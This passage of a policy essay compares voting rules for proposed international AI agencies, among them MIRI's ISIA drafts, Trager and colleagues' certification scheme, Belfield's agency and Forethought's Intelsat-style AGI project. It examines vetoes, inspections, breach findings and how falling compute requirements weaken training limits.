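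The precedents cited in the proposal do not support its voting rule. According to the proposal, the Council emulates the IAEA's Board, but the Board can outvote any of its members. The proposal models challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead by default, yet it requires every Council member to consent to an inspection. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections of their own data centres.

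### Certification, and an Intelsat for AI

Other proposals would make trade depend on membership. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates AI to an agreed standard, much as ICAO audits countries' oversight of aviation. National regulators would still deal with companies, so that foreign inspectors would not see the companies' secrets. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

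The proposed board would include representatives of leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society. Its procedures are meant to protect both groups of states and to prevent anyone from using the organisation for unrelated political ends. The key vote would be on certification. A country might have to enforce the import rules to keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that governments would therefore need to act together to avoid enforcement, rather than to achieve it as they normally do.

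In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency with a similar task. A companion treaty would stop countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. The agency could grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes and the AI summits. Whatever voting rule the agency used, its refusal to certify would hurt a country that imports chips much more than one whose companies design them.

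Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that governments build advanced AI together. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's design borrows from Intelsat, in which the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes. The nine founding members of the new project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

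Under the plan Forethought defends, voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for all countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Forethought argues that this concession is needed to secure American participation and would allow quick decisions, and that the likely alternative is American dominance without any international control.

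Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders together would hold 67 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds, so the United States would need either all eight other founders or some support from later members.

The draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for the founders' separate approval, which could make a large difference. Companies can own shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to take even major decisions alone.

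Forethought's proposal uses technical safeguards as well as votes to prevent this kind of dominance. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders consented. These safeguards would give other countries a physical veto if the United States tried to seize the project.

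### Four designs and three decisions

Suppose an agency faces three decisions that the United States opposes. It must decide whether to keep a tighter training limit in force, whether to inspect an American data centre, and whether to declare the United States in breach. Four designs give very different results.

ISIA's council decides by majority, while Scher and colleagues' agreement gives the great powers a veto. In the third design, a council of 15 needs 12 votes, or three quarters of its members, to stop an action. This design also bars the accuser and the accused from voting on an inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and on a finding of breach.

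The fourth design weights votes by computing power and requires more than half of all votes. In a hypothetical split of 100 votes, the United States has 45, China has 25 and all other members share 30.

| Design | Keep the tighter limit | Inspect the data centre | Declare a breach | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority council | 8 of 15 vote yes | 8 of 15 vote yes | 8 of 15 vote yes | Any 8 by voting no, or any 6 by staying away |
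| Great-power veto | Both agree | Both agree | Both agree | The United States or China alone |
| Action unless stopped | Stands if any 4 of 15 do not vote against it | Goes ahead if any 2 of the other 13 do not vote against it | Stands if any 2 of the other 13 do not vote against it | 12 members voting together |
| Votes weighted by computing power | More than 50 of 100 votes | More than 50 of 100 votes | More than 50 of 100 votes | The United States with 5 more votes |

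How quickly the agency can act depends less on the voting threshold than on who can act before a vote. Both MIRI drafts let the Director-General immediately tighten a limit for 30 days. The majority council could then confirm the limit after a day's wait, but under the great-power veto the United States could let it lapse by refusing to agree. The United States or China could also block the appointment of a new Director-General when the four-year term ended, much as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body. If the post stayed empty, nobody could use the emergency power.

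If limits stood unless 12 of the 15 members rejected them, they would be easy to keep, but mistakes would be hard to correct because four governments could keep a limit in force against the wishes of the other eleven.

The same default suits inspections better, because a needless inspection does less lasting damage. It may expose commercial or military secrets, but the MIRI drafts require inspectors to protect these and cap inspections at 20 a year in each country. An accuser would need only two other governments unwilling to stop the inspection, while the majority council would require eight votes in favour. If the council split in the same proportions as the IAEA's Board did over Iran in June 2025, about eight members would vote yes, so losing one of those votes could prevent the inspection.

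A wrongful finding of breach could do much more harm. Under both MIRI drafts, the Council could respond by ordering a state to surrender AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes. Few governments would accept a rule that let two members uphold such a finding against the wishes of the rest. A rule that favours action by default is therefore safer for collecting facts than for deciding whether a state is in breach.

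Weighting votes by computing power would protect the United States from inspection far more than China. Inspecting an American data centre would require more than 50 of the 55 votes not held by the United States, so China or a few smaller states could prevent it by withholding support. The United States would need only a little over 5 votes from other members to have a Chinese data centre inspected, so China would have little reason to join on these terms.

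The weights would also reward members for building more of what the agency is supposed to limit. A state that doubled its data centres would gain votes on whether it could use them. Members would have to agree on which country gets the votes for a data centre that a company from one country runs in another. Any state with secret facilities would have to reveal them to claim its full share of the votes.

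### Would the leading states accept being outvoted?

These results suggest that the leading AI states will not join an agency that can outvote them, and that an agency cannot restrain these states if they can block its decisions. If both claims are true, no voting rule can produce an agency that includes the leading AI states and also controls them.

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA without a veto on its Board, which counts against the first claim. But the Board can only make demands and report a breach, and both countries kept their vetoes in the Security Council. When the Baruch Plan proposed punishment without a veto, the Soviet Union rejected it. The ISIA draft is closer to the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA, because a majority that included neither the United States nor China could order either of them to surrender chips. The IAEA's experience is therefore weak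 evidence that the United States and China would accept the draft.

Benefits might persuade them instead. Belfield's proposal relies on access to chips, and Trager and colleagues' proposal on access to markets. Such incentives would work better on most countries than on the United States, but the United States depends on other countries too. According to MIRI, the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Forethought suggests that countries in this supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment unless the United States shared control. It concedes that governments are far from making many such threats now, but argues that they might act very differently if they thought AGI was close.

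Whether a government joins an AI agency depends more on how much it fears AI than on the voting threshold. A government that believed a rival's AI could kill everyone might see losing a vote as the smaller danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt development. If so, even a veto would not have persuaded them to join. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with steps that need no common council, such as a joint declaration, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. A voting rule could decide whether the two governments joined only once both were close to an agreement.

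### Could a body they can block restrain them?

A veto protects the state that uses it when a decision is needed to stop something, but not when a decision is needed to permit it. The second claim assumes that it always does. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, a training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could therefore stop the other's run by withholding approval, but neither could loosen the limits alone. The snapback procedure for UN sanctions on Iran worked the same way, since any permanent member could have vetoed continued sanctions relief, although none needed to in 2025.

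This works only for training that a state declares. A government that trained a model in secret would not ask for approval, and it could veto an inspection that might expose the training.

Under the agreement, neither side would have to rely on the Council to detect violations by the other. Each would run its own checks with satellites and intelligence services, and would receive everything that the technical body learned. A state with credible evidence of a violation could take Protective Actions without a vote, so a veto would not guarantee the safety of a state that cheated. The Council would review the actions afterwards.

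That answer has serious weaknesses. A threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe and could start a war. Each government would also decide for itself whether its evidence was good enough to justify an attack. In a council of two, a government that attacked on false evidence could veto any finding that the attack was unjustified. ISIA's majority could condemn the attack, which is one advantage of its larger council.

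Scher and colleagues point to arms control treaties in which the two sides mainly checked each other's compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and had no council that could outvote either side. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. The treaty shows that two powerful states can restrain each other for decades without majority voting, but that the restraint can end when one of them no longer wants it.

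Other countries could add pressure through trade. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a leading state that lost its certificate would lose its customers in every member country, and a Security Council veto could not prevent this. But those countries would have to give up some of the most capable AI in the world, and many would be tempted to make exceptions.

The second claim is therefore too strong. A body that the leading states can block may still help them apply restraints they both want, and it can restrain everyone else. It has much less power over a leading state that no longer wants those restraints.

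### Different rules for different decisions

An agency could avoid part of the dilemma by using different voting rules for different decisions. Technical staff could monitor declared data centres continuously without a vote, as both MIRI drafts provide. Challenge inspections could go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop them. A majority could then judge whether the evidence showed a breach, while sanctions or the seizure of chips would need the consent of the leading states.

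This combination would protect the United States and China from the most dangerous decisions without letting them suppress the facts. A finding of breach might then lead to no common response, as with the IAEA and Iran, but it could still help governments that wanted to act through their own trade laws.

An agency could also require broader agreement to raise a limit on dangerous training than to lower one. This makes sense because a mistake in raising a limit might be impossible to undo. But a government that was behind in AI could then vote for lower limits to hold back its rivals. An expiry date of 30 days, as in the MIRI drafts, would reduce the harm from such a vote, but it would also let opponents of a lower limit wait for it to expire.

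Governments would also dispute which rule applied. The ISIA draft lets a Council majority change "specific definitions and implementation methods", while "fundamental revisions" need the acceptance of every party. If the Council cut the limit on training from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, it would change only a number, but it would ban every run that the treaty had previously allowed under supervision. A state that lost the vote could argue that the decision amounted to a treaty amendment, as Russia did when the OPCW's members voted to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The draft does not specify who would settle the dispute.

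### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Belfield thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is in some ways better than it looks. Training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive facilities, and regulators could focus on five to ten companies. Each type of sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. These features make computing power easier to monitor, but they don't help in choosing a voting rule.

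An international AI agency could survive the absence of most governments, but not that of either leader, the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Each would therefore have a de facto veto over the agency's success, even if the charter gave every member an equal vote.

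Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has no seat in most international organisations. It accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Under such an arrangement, Taiwan would carry out some of the agency's most important rules without a vote on them.

Private companies train most of the leading AI models, whereas nuclear weapons programmes belong to governments. A government that votes for a limit on AI therefore also needs the legal power to impose it on these companies, and their lobbying may influence its vote. In response, Trager and colleagues would put technical experts and civil society on the board, while Forethought would let companies own shares but not vote.

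Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review. The Baruch Plan failed even with that shared sense of danger. The review suggests that AI governance may develop as a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

AI also changes faster than the material that nuclear inspectors count. Scher and colleagues cite a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third every year. At that rate, if a training limit stayed the same for two years, developers could stay within it and train models that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The council would have to lower the limit by almost 9 per cent a month to keep its effect constant. The MIRI drafts try to slow this progress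 by restricting research, but a single discovery can still bring a sudden jump. The study estimates that one new model design, the transformer, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A state that wanted looser limits would therefore not need to win a vote. It could block every attempt to tighten them, and they would weaken as training methods improved.
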